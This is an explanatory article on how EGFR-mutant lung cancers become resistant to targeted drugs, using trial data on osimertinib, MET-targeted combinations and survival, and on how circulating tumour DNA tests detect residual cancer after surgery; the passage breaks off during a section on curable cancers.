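The T790M mutation, which Hata and colleagues saw both before and during treatment, was once the main known reason that drugs for EGFR-mutant lung cancer stopped working. Chemists then designed a drug that works despite T790M. The cancers became resistant to that drug too, through other mechanisms, and researchers have since tested treatments against several of those mechanisms.

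EGFR sits in the cell's outer membrane. When a growth factor, a protein that signals cells to divide, attaches to the part of EGFR outside the cell, two EGFR proteins pair up. The part of each protein inside the cell, called a kinase, then attaches phosphate groups to the other protein. The kinase takes the phosphate from ATP, a small molecule that carries energy around the cell and fits into a pocket in the kinase. The phosphate groups switch on two chains of signals. One runs through BRAF and MEK, and vemurafenib interrupts it in melanoma. The other runs through the proteins PI3K and AKT and helps the cell survive.

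Most of these cancers have one of two mutations in EGFR. Some have lost a few amino acids from the kinase (an exon 19 deletion). Others have L858R, a swap of one amino acid at position 858. L858R makes up 40 to 45 per cent of EGFR mutations, according to *Dynamic clonal evolution of multiple bypass resistance mechanisms in EGFR-mutant lung adenocarcinoma* (Zhang and Yin, 2026). Either mutation holds the kinase in its active shape, so the cell receives a constant signal to grow.

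The first EGFR inhibitors, gefitinib and erlotinib, occupy the pocket where ATP normally binds. The IPASS trial compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in East Asia. Among the 261 patients whose cancers had an EGFR mutation, median progression-free survival was 9.5 months on gefitinib and 6.3 months on chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 0.48.

### How T790M restores growth

About half of the cancers that relapse on gefitinib or erlotinib have the T790M mutation, which replaces a small amino acid at the entrance to the pocket with a bulkier one. *The T790M mutation in EGFR kinase causes drug resistance by increasing the affinity for ATP* (Yun et al., 2008) found that gefitinib still bound the mutant quite well, but ATP now bound much more tightly and displaced it. Researchers had first assumed that the bulkier amino acid kept the drug out.

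For a drug that competes with ATP, the concentration needed to block half of the kinase's activity is

*K* × (1 + *A*/*M*).

*K* is lower when the drug binds more tightly, *A* is the concentration of ATP in the cell, and *M* is lower when the kinase binds ATP more tightly. *M* is about 150 micromolar with L858R alone and about 8 micromolar when T790M is also present. At an ATP concentration of 1,000 micromolar, the term in brackets therefore rises from 7.7 to 126, or about 16-fold. Gefitinib also binds the double mutant about four times more weakly, so blocking it takes roughly 65 times as much drug.

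Doctors can't raise the dose that far because normal EGFR also binds ATP tightly. Patients can tolerate gefitinib because L858R weakens the kinase's binding to ATP, so a moderate dose blocks the mutant protein while sparing much of the normal EGFR in the skin and gut. T790M removes most of this difference between mutant and normal EGFR.

### Osimertinib

Osimertinib also enters the ATP pocket, but it forms a permanent chemical bond with a cysteine, the amino acid at position 797 on the pocket's edge. Once the bond has formed, ATP cannot displace the drug. Osimertinib blocks mutant EGFR, with or without T790M, at much lower concentrations than it blocks normal EGFR.

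The AURA3 trial compared osimertinib with platinum-based chemotherapy in 419 patients whose cancers had progressed on an earlier EGFR inhibitor and carried the T790M mutation. Twice as many patients received osimertinib as chemotherapy. Median progression-free survival was 10.1 months on osimertinib and 4.4 months on chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.30). Tumours shrank in 71 per cent of patients on osimertinib and 31 per cent of those on chemotherapy.

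Researchers then asked whether patients would do better if they took osimertinib first, before T790M could take over. The FLAURA trial randomly assigned 556 untreated patients to either osimertinib or one of two older drugs, gefitinib or erlotinib. *Recent Advances in the Management of EGFR-Mutated Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that median progression-free survival was 18.9 months on osimertinib and 10.2 months on the older drugs, with a hazard ratio of 0.46. Severe side effects were also less common on osimertinib, at 34 per cent against 45 per cent.

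### C797S and the drugs designed for it

Osimertinib bonds to a cysteine that the C797S mutation replaces with serine. The drug cannot form this bond with serine, so it can only compete with ATP, and it does so poorly.

Which drugs still work against cells with C797S depends on whether the cells also have T790M. Niederst and colleagues (2015) tested this in laboratory cells in *The Allelic Context of the C797S Mutation Acquired upon Treatment with Third-Generation EGFR Inhibitors Impacts Sensitivity to Subsequent Treatment Strategies*. Cells with C797S but not T790M were still sensitive to gefitinib. If the two mutations were on different copies of the EGFR gene, gefitinib and osimertinib together could block both mutant proteins. If they were on the same copy, neither drug worked, alone or combined.

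The order of treatment therefore affects which resistant cells appear. A patient who takes gefitinib and then osimertinib may end up with T790M and C797S in the same protein. If the patient takes osimertinib first, T790M gives a cell no advantage, so if C797S arises, it will usually be without T790M.

Regulators had not approved any drug aimed at C797S by September 2026. One candidate, BH-30643, does not need to bond with position 797. BlossomHill Therapeutics (2026) reported in a company announcement that the drug shrank tumours in 18 of 40 patients with C797S, two of whom still awaited a confirming scan. About a third of the 40 also had T790M, and nearly all had taken osimertinib. After a median of 6.9 months, 25 were still on treatment. The trial has no comparison group, and with so few patients the true response rate could be anywhere from 29 to 62 per cent. The company plans a phase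 2 trial for early 2027.

Other mutations in EGFR can block these drugs. Yu and colleagues describe a patient whose cancer acquired one called I744M and became resistant to all three EGFR inhibitors tested on the patient's cells. A drug made for just one such mutation would have very few patients to test it on.

### Resistance that bypasses EGFR

A cancer cell can also get its growth signal elsewhere while EGFR stays blocked. The most common way is MET amplification, in which the cell gains extra copies of the gene for MET, another receptor on the cell surface. The extra MET protein switches on the PI3K and AKT chain through a partner called ERBB3. A BRAF mutation restarts the other chain below EGFR. In a RET fusion, part of the RET gene joins another gene, and the resulting protein can switch on both chains.

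Doctors can treat MET-driven resistance by adding savolitinib, which blocks MET, and continuing osimertinib, because EGFR could start signalling again without it. The SAFFRON trial compared this pair with chemotherapy in patients who had progressed on osimertinib and whose tumours had high levels of MET protein or extra copies of the gene. AstraZeneca, which makes osimertinib and sells savolitinib, reports in *TAGRISSO® plus savolitinib reduced the risk of disease progression or death* (2026) that median progression-free survival was 7.6 months with the pair and 5.4 months with chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 0.55. American regulators expect to decide on the combination in the second quarter of 2027, according to the company's *Savolitinib plus TAGRISSO® (osimertinib) granted Priority Review in the US*.

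Zhang and Yin followed a 62-year-old man, whose tumor had the L858R mutation, through several of these changes. After surgery he took aumolertinib, a drug similar to osimertinib. His doctors kept him on it and added other drugs as new changes appeared.

| Sample | Changes found in MET, BRAF and RET | Treatment that followed | Time until progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tumour, September 2022 | None | Aumolertinib | 20 months |
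| Lymph node, May 2024 | MET amplification | Savolitinib added | 11 months |
| Fluid around the lungs, June 2025 | BRAF mutation and RET fusion | RET drug and chemotherapy added, savolitinib stopped | 6 months |
| Fluid around the lungs, January 2026 | MET amplification again | A different MET drug added | 2 months |

He died in April 2026. L858R was in every sample, so the cancer was still the same clone. In the June 2025 sample, the BRAF mutation was about 29 per cent as common as L858R. If the cells carrying each mutation had one copy of it, only about three in ten cancer cells had the BRAF mutation. The doctors next targeted RET and did not target BRAF, partly because he was frail and the usual drugs against BRAF have severe side effects when combined with an EGFR inhibitor.

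Zhang and Yin think that small subclones with these changes were present from the start and expanded one after another. But the samples came from different parts of the body, and the test could not detect mutations present in less than 1 per cent of the DNA. The MET-amplified cells may have been growing somewhere else in June 2025. The evidence comes from one unusual patient, and they knew of no earlier report of all three changes appearing in turn.

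A few cancers become resistant by changing into a different type of lung cancer. Most EGFR-mutant tumours are adenocarcinomas, which resemble gland tissue, but some relapse as small-cell cancer, which grows faster and has features of hormone-producing cells. These cells typically still have the original EGFR mutation but make little EGFR protein, so blocking it has little effect. They have usually lost working copies of two genes that restrain growth, *TP53* and *RB1*. Yu and colleagues found a higher risk of this change in adenocarcinomas with an active *MYC* gene. Doctors usually switch to the chemotherapy they use for other small-cell cancers, which often shrinks the tumour but rarely controls it for long.

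### Did better EGFR drugs make resistance harder to target?

In the FLAURA trial, similar patients took older and newer EGFR inhibitors, so the drugs can be compared directly. In *Candidate mechanisms of acquired resistance to first-line osimertinib in EGFR-mutated advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Chmielecki, Gray and colleagues (2023) looked for resistance mutations in the blood of 109 patients after osimertinib treatment. An earlier analysis covered 129 patients who had taken gefitinib or erlotinib. A companion study examined 78 patients from AURA3, who took osimertinib as a later treatment.

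| Change found in the blood | After gefitinib or erlotinib | After first-line osimertinib | After later osimertinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| T790M | 47% | None acquired | Present beforehand, undetectable in half at relapse |
| C797S or another change at position 797 | Rare | 6% | 18% |
| MET amplification | 4% | 16% | 18% |
| BRAF V600E mutation | Rare | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| RET fusion | Rare | Under 5% | Under 5% |

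Blood tests of this kind cannot detect a change into small-cell cancer, which requires a biopsy. Biopsy studies, most of them small, have found this change in about 3 to 15 per cent of relapses, with no clear difference between first-line and later osimertinib. The blood tests also miss tumours that make too much MET protein without extra copies of the gene. This probably explains much of why AstraZeneca's figure for MET-driven resistance, one in three patients, is about twice the figure in the table.

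Osimertinib removed T790M as a route to resistance, and MET amplification became about four times as common among relapses as it had been with the older drugs. Part of that rise occurred because, with T790M gone, every other mechanism made up a larger share of relapses. If we exclude the 60 or so patients with T790M from the older-drug group, 5 of the remaining 69 (7 per cent) had MET amplification. The 16 per cent after osimertinib is about twice that, and with numbers this small the remaining difference could be chance. Patients also took osimertinib for longer, which gave rarer kinds of resistant cell more time to grow. So osimertinib changed the mix of resistance, but it may not have made MET amplification much more likely in any one patient.

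Resistance to osimertinib is harder to target than resistance to the older drugs. The T790M mutation explained about half of the relapses on those drugs, and osimertinib worked well against it. No single change is nearly as common after osimertinib, and in many patients a blood test finds no explanation. Drugs matched to the changes that are found have also been less effective. Compared with chemotherapy, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.30 for osimertinib in cancers with T790M and 0.55 for the savolitinib combination in MET-driven cancers. However, patients in SAFFRON, the savolitinib trial, had cancer that had already progressed on osimertinib, so the two trials don't allow a fair comparison of the drugs.

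A treatment can work without targeting the resistance mutation. Izalontamab brengitecan is an antibody that carries chemotherapy to cells with EGFR or a related receptor on their surface. OncLive's *Iza-Bren Improves PFS vs Platinum Chemo in EGFR-Mutated NSCLC After Third-Generation TKI* (2026) reports median progression-free survival of 11.1 months in patients whose cancer had progressed on osimertinib or a similar drug, significantly longer than on platinum chemotherapy. Because the antibody only has to bind the receptor, a mutation inside the ATP pocket should not stop it, though losing the receptor probably would.

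### Adding a second treatment from the start

Two large trials tested whether patients do better if they start on more than osimertinib, since a cell that resists one treatment may be sensitive to another. FLAURA2 randomly assigned 557 untreated patients to osimertinib alone or with chemotherapy. The chemotherapy was pemetrexed and a platinum drug for four cycles, then pemetrexed alone for as long as it helped. *Optimizing first-line therapy for advanced EGFR-mutated NSCLC* reports a median progression-free survival of 25.5 months with chemotherapy and 16.7 months without it, with a hazard ratio of 0.62.

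MARIPOSA tested amivantamab, an antibody that attaches to both EGFR and MET outside the cell, together with lazertinib, which works much like osimertinib. Of its 1,074 patients, 429 received this pair, 429 received osimertinib, and the rest received lazertinib alone. *Prevalence and Clinical Implications of Somatic and Germline EGFR Mutations* reports that median progression-free survival was 23.7 months on the pair and 16.6 months on osimertinib.

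MARIPOSA also shows that doctors can suppress a likely route to resistance before it appears. In an early analysis of blood samples that Besse and colleagues presented in 2024, about 4 per cent of patients had MET amplification after the pair of drugs, compared with about 14 per cent after osimertinib. About 1 per cent had resistance mutations in EGFR itself, compared with about 8 per cent after osimertinib. Patients on the pair, which blocks EGFR from both outside and inside the cell, therefore had fewer relapses that a drug against MET or C797S could treat, but they also went longer before relapsing.

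For some patients, the second target can be detected at diagnosis. The SANOVO trial in China enrolled untreated patients whose tumours already made too much MET protein. HUTCHMED (2026), which developed savolitinib with AstraZeneca, reports median progression-free survival of 24.9 months on savolitinib plus osimertinib, compared with 13.8 months on osimertinib alone (hazard ratio 0.56). Patients on osimertinib alone had longer median progression-free survival in FLAURA, FLAURA2 and MARIPOSA. This fits the idea that MET was already helping some cells to survive in the SANOVO patients, although they also differed from the patients in those trials in other ways.

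Both of the more widely used combinations have more side effects than osimertinib.

| Trial | Severe side effects on the combination | On osimertinib alone | Common additional problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA2 | 73% | 36% | Anaemia, nausea, loss of appetite |
| MARIPOSA | 80% | 52% | Skin reactions, blood clots, reactions to infusions |

In FLAURA2, 54 per cent of patients on the combination stopped at least one of its drugs because of side effects, compared with 7 per cent on osimertinib alone, according to CancerNetwork (2026). Most of the combination patients who stopped a drug could keep taking osimertinib. In the first report on MARIPOSA, *Amivantamab plus Lazertinib in Previously Untreated EGFR-Mutated Advanced NSCLC* (2024), 10 per cent of patients on amivantamab plus lazertinib stopped all their drugs because of treatment-related side effects, compared with 3 per cent on osimertinib.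 The review *Amivantamab Plus Lazertinib and Platin-Based Chemotherapy Plus Osimertinib in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC* points out that patients have these side effects when osimertinib alone would generally be controlling their disease.

That is the main argument for holding chemotherapy back until osimertinib fails. But many patients never reach the second treatment. *Second‐Line Therapy Following Osimertinib in Metastatic EGFR‐Mutated Non‐Small‐Cell Lung Cancer* reports that 91 of the 151 patients who had stopped osimertinib in FLAURA2's comparison group went on to another therapy. In larger groups outside trials, 42 per cent of European patients and 56 per cent of American patients went on to another therapy, and most of the others died first.

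Suppose chemotherapy adds ten months of life whether a patient takes it early or late. If everyone receives it at the start, alongside osimertinib, the average gain is ten months. If doctors save it for relapse and only 55 per cent of patients receive it, the average gain is 5.5 months. The combination would then come out 4.5 months ahead even if it did nothing to prevent resistance. FLAURA2 shows that starting with both treatments is better than osimertinib followed by whatever patients actually received. It does not show that the combination would beat a sequence in which every patient got chemotherapy at relapse, although doctors cannot guarantee that sequence.

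Patients who also have *TP53* mutations may benefit more than others from added chemotherapy. *Optimizing first-line therapy for advanced EGFR-mutated NSCLC* cites early results from the TOP trial, which studied these patients. Their median progression-free survival was 34 months with added chemotherapy and 15.6 months without it.

### Did patients live longer?

Progression-free survival can improve without patients living longer, because patients in the comparison group may live just as long after switching drugs. The table gives overall survival in the same trials.

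| Trial | Treatments compared | Median survival (months) | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPASS, patients with EGFR mutations | Gefitinib or chemotherapy | 21.6 v 21.9 | 1.00 (0.76–1.33) |
| AURA3 | Osimertinib or chemotherapy | 26.8 v 22.5 | 0.87 (0.67–1.12) |
| FLAURA | Osimertinib or an older EGFR inhibitor | 38.6 v 31.8 | 0.80 (0.64–1.00) |
| FLAURA2 | Osimertinib with or without chemotherapy | 47.5 v 37.6 | 0.72 (0.59–0.88) |
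| MARIPOSA | Amivantamab and lazertinib, or osimertinib | Not reached v 36.7 | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |
| SAFFRON | Osimertinib and savolitinib, or chemotherapy | 17.8 v 12.9 | 0.68 (0.50–0.91) |

IPASS and AURA3 did not show longer survival, but most patients in their chemotherapy groups later took an EGFR inhibitor. In AURA3, 73 per cent of the chemotherapy group switched to osimertinib. The trials therefore compared taking the drug earlier with taking it later, and they can't show how long patients would have lived without it. Osimertinib held back T790M-positive cancers for more than twice as long as chemotherapy, so it would be surprising if it added nothing to survival, but AURA3 does not prove that it did.

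The evidence is better for the later steps. FLAURA's confidence interval only just reaches 1, so its result is borderline, and about three in ten patients in the comparison group later took osimertinib. FLAURA2, MARIPOSA and SAFFRON show a clear gain. For MARIPOSA, *Overall Survival with Amivantamab-Lazertinib in EGFR-Mutated Advanced NSCLC* (2025) reports three-year survival of 60 per cent on the combination and 51 per cent on osimertinib. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Overall survival benefit achieved with amivantamab plus lazertinib in advanced EGFR-mutated NSCLC* (2025) gives a projected gain of a year or more in median survival, which could not yet be measured because fewer than half of the patients on the combination had died.

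AstraZeneca's *TAGRISSO® (osimertinib) plus chemotherapy demonstrated unprecedented landmark survival* (2026) reports the latest FLAURA2 figures, with five-year survival of 41 per cent on osimertinib plus chemotherapy and 27 per cent on osimertinib alone. Of the patients on the combination who were alive after two years, about 21 per cent died in the third year. About 22 per cent of the remainder died in the fourth year, and 17 per cent of those still alive died in the fifth. These rates suggest that the combination extended survival without curing a large group of patients, since a cure should have made deaths rare among those who lived longest.

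## Why does cancer return after tests find none?

Surgeons can often remove all the lung cancer they can see, and scans afterwards may look normal. But 30 to 50 per cent of people with non-small-cell lung cancer relapse after surgery, according to the review *Circulating Tumor DNA as a Prognostic and Predictive Biomarker in Lung Cancer*. These relapses grow from minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that remain after treatment but are too few for scans or microscopes to detect.

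Every test has a detection limit, the smallest amount of cancer it can reliably find. The review gives a limit of 2 to 3 millimetres for a CT scan. At a billion cells per cubic centimetre, a deposit of that size contains about 4 to 14 million cells. A patient with a clear scan could therefore have no cancer or several million cancer cells.

### Counting leukaemia cells

Leukaemia usually starts in the bone marrow, so doctors can look for the cells directly in a marrow sample. They generally count a patient as in remission once fewer than one in 20 of the marrow cells they see under a microscope is an immature "blast" cell. Two other methods can find leukaemia cells at much lower levels.

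In flow cytometry, a laboratory mixes the sample with antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and attach to particular proteins on the cells. The cells then pass a laser one at a time, and detectors record the colours each gives off. Leukaemia cells often have a combination of proteins that healthy marrow cells lack. The method can typically find one leukaemia cell in 10,000 to 100,000.

Sequencing can detect even rarer cancer cells in leukaemias of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognise infections. Each lymphocyte rearranges some of its genes as it matures, so the cells of a leukaemia that grew from one lymphocyte usually share the same rearranged stretch of DNA. A laboratory can count copies of that stretch to find about one leukaemia cell among a million cells, if the sample is large enough.

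An adult has roughly a trillion (10¹²) marrow cells. If a test can detect no fewer than one leukaemia cell in a million, a patient could have nearly a million leukaemia cells and still test negative. A million cells need only 20 doublings to become a trillion.

A marrow sample can also miss leukaemia cells by chance. If one marrow cell in a million is leukaemic, a sample of a million cells has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Even if the leukaemia cells were evenly spread through the marrow, the laboratory would need to examine about three million cells to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

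### Looking for tumour DNA in blood

After surgery for a solid tumour, doctors rarely know where to look for remaining cancer cells, so they test the blood. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the bloodstream. Most come from healthy cells, and the fragments from cancer cells are called circulating tumour DNA.

The most sensitive tests are usually tumour-informed. A laboratory sequences the removed tumour, picks mutations found only in it and searches for them in the patient's blood.

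The number of DNA fragments in the tube limits what any such test can find. Suppose a blood sample yields 10,000 copies of the genome, and at any position the test tracks, one copy in 100,000 carries the tumour's mutation. The sample will contain an average of 10,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1 fragments with any given mutation. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of samples, the mutation is absent from the tube, so the laboratory can't detect it however accurately it reads the DNA.

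Tracking 50 mutations raises the average to 5 mutant fragments and the chance of at least one to 1 − exp(−5), or about 99 per cent. The table also includes results for a tumour share of the DNA ten times smaller.

| Mutations tracked | Chance at one copy in 100,000 | Chance at one copy in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 1,800 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

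These figures count any single mutant fragment as a detection, but sequencing machines make errors that look like mutations. Laboratories remove most of these errors by comparing several readings of the same original fragment. A test that reads 50 positions in 10,000 genome copies examines 500,000 fragments. If one fragment in a million still shows a false mutation after this comparison, the test would find at least one in 39 per cent of people without cancer. Real tests therefore require a stronger signal than a single mutant fragment.

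Abbosh, Frankell and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking early lung cancer metastatic dissemination in TRACERx using ctDNA*, tested how sample size affects detection, using samples with a known amount of mutant DNA. When one copy in 10,000 was mutant and the test tracked 50 mutations, it detected the mutant DNA more than 90 per cent of the time in samples with at least 20 billionths of a gram of DNA. It detected mutant DNA less often in smaller samples, although even half that amount of DNA should contain about 15 mutant fragments.

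### How well do blood tests predict relapse?

Abbosh and colleagues studied patients in TRACERx, the British lung cancer project, using a test that tracked about 200 mutations. They had blood samples from 108 patients that were taken within 120 days of surgery and before any further treatment.

| Blood test after surgery | Patients | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| Negative | 81 | 26 (32%) |
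| All | 108 | 51 (47%) |

A positive result strongly predicted relapse, but the test detected only 25 of the 51 patients who relapsed, a sensitivity of 49 per cent. A negative result lowered a patient's estimated risk of relapse from 47 to 32 per cent.

The test was positive in 71 per cent of patients whose cancer returned within a year of surgery, but in only 31 per cent of those who relapsed later. Repeated tests helped, since 16 of the 81 patients with a negative first result later tested positive, before or at relapse, typically after three negative tests.

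Lead time is the time from the first positive blood test until doctors can confirm a relapse by other means, usually a scan. The median in this study was 119 days, but individual lead times ranged from zero to more than three years.

*Ultrasensitive ctDNA detection for preoperative disease stratification in early-stage lung adenocarcinoma* (Black, Bartha and colleagues, 2025) reports on a test that tracks about 1,800 mutations and can detect one to three mutant copies in a million. In blood taken before surgery, it found tumour DNA in 81 per cent of patients with adenocarcinoma, compared with 42 per cent for the earlier test.

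The same group then used the newer test on 2,994 blood samples from 431 patients (Black, Karasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal ultrasensitive ctDNA monitoring for high-resolution lung cancer risk prediction*). Busch (2026), in *The faintest signal in blood can reveal whether lung cancer is returning*, reports that a test between 10 and 120 days after surgery was positive in 62 per cent of the patients who relapsed and negative in 93 per cent of those who did not. The median lead time was 158 days. The researchers ignored blood taken in the first days after surgery because it can still contain DNA from the removed tumour.

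If 47 per cent of patients would relapse, as in the earlier study, patients with a negative result on the newer test would still have about a 27 per cent risk of relapse. If only 10 per cent would relapse, their risk would be about 4 per cent. The risk after a negative test therefore depends on how likely relapse was beforehand, and it is zero only if the test detects every patient who would relapse.

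The newer test can detect tumour DNA in amounts roughly 25 times smaller than the older one can, yet in the first example it lowers the risk after a negative result only from 32 to 27 per cent. One reason is that some cancers release very little DNA. In the earlier study, 17 of the 42 patients with adenocarcinomas of at least 10 cubic centimetres (about ten billion cells) tested negative before surgery, compared with only 2 of 50 patients with other types of lung cancer that large. The adenocarcinomas that released detectable DNA had more activity in genes for cell division than those that did not.

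Whether a test detects the remaining cells also depends on where they are. Abbosh and colleagues detected tumour DNA after surgery in three of the seven patients who relapsed only in the brain, but in all seven who relapsed in the brain and elsewhere.

False positives are less common, though one patient who never relapsed tested positive seven times out of eight. The tumour sample probably contained a cluster of immune cells with their own mutations, which the test was tracking.

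### Does acting on the result help patients?

A test can predict relapse accurately without helping patients if no available treatment kills the cells it finds. Lead time can also give a false impression of benefit. Suppose a patient has a positive blood test in January, has a relapse visible on a scan in June, and dies in December. Counting from the blood test instead of the scan adds five months to the measured survival, even though the patient dies on the same day. To find out whether acting on the test helps, researchers have to randomly assign patients to different treatments.

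The DYNAMIC trial tested whether patients could safely have less chemotherapy. It enrolled 455 people after surgery for stage II colon cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes. Two thirds had blood tests four and seven weeks after surgery, and received chemotherapy only if either test was positive. Doctors decided on chemotherapy for the others in the usual way. The review *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer* reports that 15 per cent of the tested group received chemotherapy, compared with 28 per cent of the standard group.

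Five years later, 88 per cent of the tested group and 87 per cent of the standard group were alive without a recurrence, according to *Circulating tumor DNA analysis guiding adjuvant therapy in stage II colon cancer* (2025). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.8 percentage points worse with testing to 8 points better. Testing therefore spared some patients chemotherapy with no measurable drop in recurrence-free survival, although a small drop is possible.

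Most relapses in the tested group still came after negative tests. *Report from the 24th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference* describes an early analysis of 23 such relapses. Eight were confined to the area of the original tumour, and all eight patients had tested negative. Seven of the 15 patients whose cancer returned elsewhere in the body had also tested negative.

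Nearly all the patients who tested positive in DYNAMIC were meant to receive chemotherapy, so the trial did not show that it helped them. Tumour DNA disappeared from the blood of about 88 per cent of those treated. Of the patients whose blood stayed clear of it, 97 per cent were free of recurrence at five years, though some of them might have done well without chemotherapy. In the lung cancer study, 12 patients tested positive before further treatment such as chemotherapy. Eleven of them relapsed, including five whose blood had tested negative after that treatment.

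**DYNAMIC-III** tested whether to adjust chemotherapy based on a blood test in patients with stage III colon cancer, which has reached the lymph nodes. Doctors first chose the chemotherapy they would normally give. Patients then had the blood test five to six weeks after surgery, and the trial randomly assigned them either to their doctor's original plan or to adjusted treatment, which was milder after a negative result and stronger after a positive one.

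Among the 702 patients who tested negative, 35 per cent of the adjusted group received oxaliplatin, a drug that can damage nerves, compared with 89 per cent of the standard group, as ESMO Daily Reporter's *ctDNA-guided adjuvant chemotherapy in colon cancer not ready for prime time* reports. The adjusted group had fewer severe side effects (6.2 against 10.6 per cent) and fewer hospital admissions, according to Springer Medicine. But Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the adjusted group were alive without recurrence, compared with 88 per cent of the standard group. MedPath's *DYNAMIC-III trial shows promise for ctDNA-guided chemotherapy de-escalation* reports that the trial could not rule out a loss larger than the limit it had set in advance. The trial therefore did not show that the milder treatment was as good, though some patients may reasonably accept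 the risk in return for fewer side effects.

Stronger chemotherapy did not help the 259 patients who tested positive. *Highlights of ASCO 2025* reports a median recurrence-free survival of 29.2 months for the group assigned to stronger treatment and 36.8 months for the standard group. The hazard ratio was 1.11, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.83 to 1.48, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Most of the standard group were already taking oxaliplatin with a second drug. If the remaining cells could survive both drugs, a longer course or a third chemotherapy drug might add little, but the trial did not test the cells for resistance.

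**IMvigor011** tested a different kind of drug, atezolizumab, in people whose bladder had been removed after cancer grew into its muscle. Atezolizumab blocks PD-L1, a protein that restrains immune cells. An earlier trial gave the drug to such patients without selecting them by blood test and found no clear benefit. When researchers later tested stored blood samples from that trial, patients with tumour DNA in their blood appeared to have benefited (hazard ratio 0.59), according to *Using ctDNA to Inform Adjuvant Therapy for Urologic Malignancies*.

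The IMvigor011 trial was designed to check this. According to the review *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, 761 patients with clear scans had blood tests every six weeks for nine months and again at one year. The trial randomly assigned 250 patients with positive tests, two thirds to atezolizumab and one third to a placebo.

*Immunotherapy in urological cancers* reports a median disease-free survival of 9.9 months on atezolizumab and 4.8 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.64). Median overall survival was 32.8 months on atezolizumab and 21.1 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.59, 95 per cent interval 0.39 to 0.90). This is direct evidence that treating patients after a positive test can lengthen their lives, but not that it cures most of them, since half of those on the drug had relapsed or died within ten months.

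The 357 patients who kept testing negative received no further treatment. After one year, 95 per cent were alive and free of disease, and after two years, 88 per cent were. So some patients relapsed even after a year of negative tests.

A blood test has guided treatment well when doctors had a drug that worked on the remaining cells, or when most patients who tested negative needed no drug. IMvigor011 did not compare waiting for a positive test with treating everyone immediately, so it cannot show that waiting is better. The ALTAIR trial gave a chemotherapy combination or a placebo to colorectal cancer patients whose tests became positive after standard treatment. It missed its main goal, with a hazard ratio of 0.79 and an interval from 0.60 to 1.05. However, the review *Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers* describes a 2026 trial, CIRCULATE AIO, as the first randomised sign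 that a positive test may identify patients with stage II colon cancer whom chemotherapy would help.

### Are the surviving cells the same as the original tumour?

A tumour-informed test looks for mutations found in the tumour that the surgeon removed, so it could fail if the surviving cells no longer had them. This is probably uncommon when the test tracks trunk mutations, which nearly all the cancer's cells inherit. *Analysis of Plasma Cell-Free DNA by Ultradeep Sequencing* followed 75 people with colorectal cancer, and its blood test missed two relapses. When the researchers sequenced the metastases from those two relapses, they found the mutations the test had been tracking. The test more likely missed them because the blood samples contained too little of the tumours' DNA.

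The surviving cells can differ from the original tumour in ways that affect treatment. Lorenz, Hillmer and Brägelmann (2023) report in *Predicting the next move* that lung tumours and their metastases in TRACERx shared about 69 per cent of driver mutations; the rest were in only one of the two. A blood test may detect the cancer but miss such a difference. When one DNA copy in 1,000 came from the tumour, Abbosh and colleagues could typically detect a subclone only if it made up at least 20 per cent of the cancer cells. Some surviving cells may also be persister cells, and a deposit in which few cells divide or die would probably release little DNA.

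Treatment can make an old tumour sample a poor guide to the next drug. *The emerging roles of NGS-based liquid biopsy in non-small cell lung cancer* (Zhang, Zhou and Wu, 2017) describes a comparison of blood and tissue tests in 229 patients with advanced disease. When a blood test found L858R or an exon 19 deletion, the EGFR mutations that usually drive these cancers from the start, the tissue sample almost always had it too. When a blood test found the resistance mutation T790M, only 27 per cent of the tissue samples had it. Zhang and colleagues think the cancers had acquired T790M later.

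## Why can some cancers be cured although they evolve?

Some cancers disappear under treatment and never return, even when they had spread through the body. Doctors infer a cure from years without a relapse, because no test can show that every cancer cell is dead. The table gives survival for four cancers that treatment often cures.

| Cancer | Usual treatment | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
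| Testicular cancer (non-seminoma) that has spread | Cisplatin and etoposide, often with a third drug | 96%, 89% or 67%, depending on risk group |
| Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children | Several chemotherapy drugs over two to three years | About 90% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | Usually four or more drugs, sometimes with radiotherapy | Nearly 90% |
| Acute promyelocytic leukaemia, not high-risk | Retinoic acid and arsenic | 96% |

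The figures for childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin lymphoma are approximate and apply to wealthy countries. The testicular cancer figures come from *Predicting Outcomes in Men With Metastatic Nonseminomatous Germ Cell Tumors (NSGCT)*, which covers 9,728 men treated between 1990 and 2013. The promyelocytic leukaemia figure comes from 212 patients in *Reawakening Differentiation Therapy in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, of whom 5.5 per cent relapsed within five years. Five-year survival is only a rough guide to cure. *Ultra-late relapse of acute promyelocytic leukemia 18 years after complete remission* (Gao, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose leukaemia returned after 18 years.

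These cancers can also become resistant. According to *Recent advances in testicular germ cell tumours*, the first drug treatment fails to cure up to 30 per cent of patients whose testicular cancer has spread. Once the disease no longer responds to platinum drugs such as cisplatin, doctors cure fewer than 5 per cent of patients.

### How repeated treatment can kill every cell

A dose of chemotherapy tends to kill a fixed share of the cancer cells, however many there are. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* (Palmer, Chidley and Sorger, 2019) traces this rule to experiments on leukaemia that Skipper, Schabel and Wilcox published in 1964.

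Suppose a patient has 10 billion cancer cells and each cycle of treatment kills 99 per cent of them. If cells survive independently and *m* remain on average, the chance that none remains is exp(−*m*). The last column shows what happens if one cell in a million (10,000 cells) resists the drug from the start.

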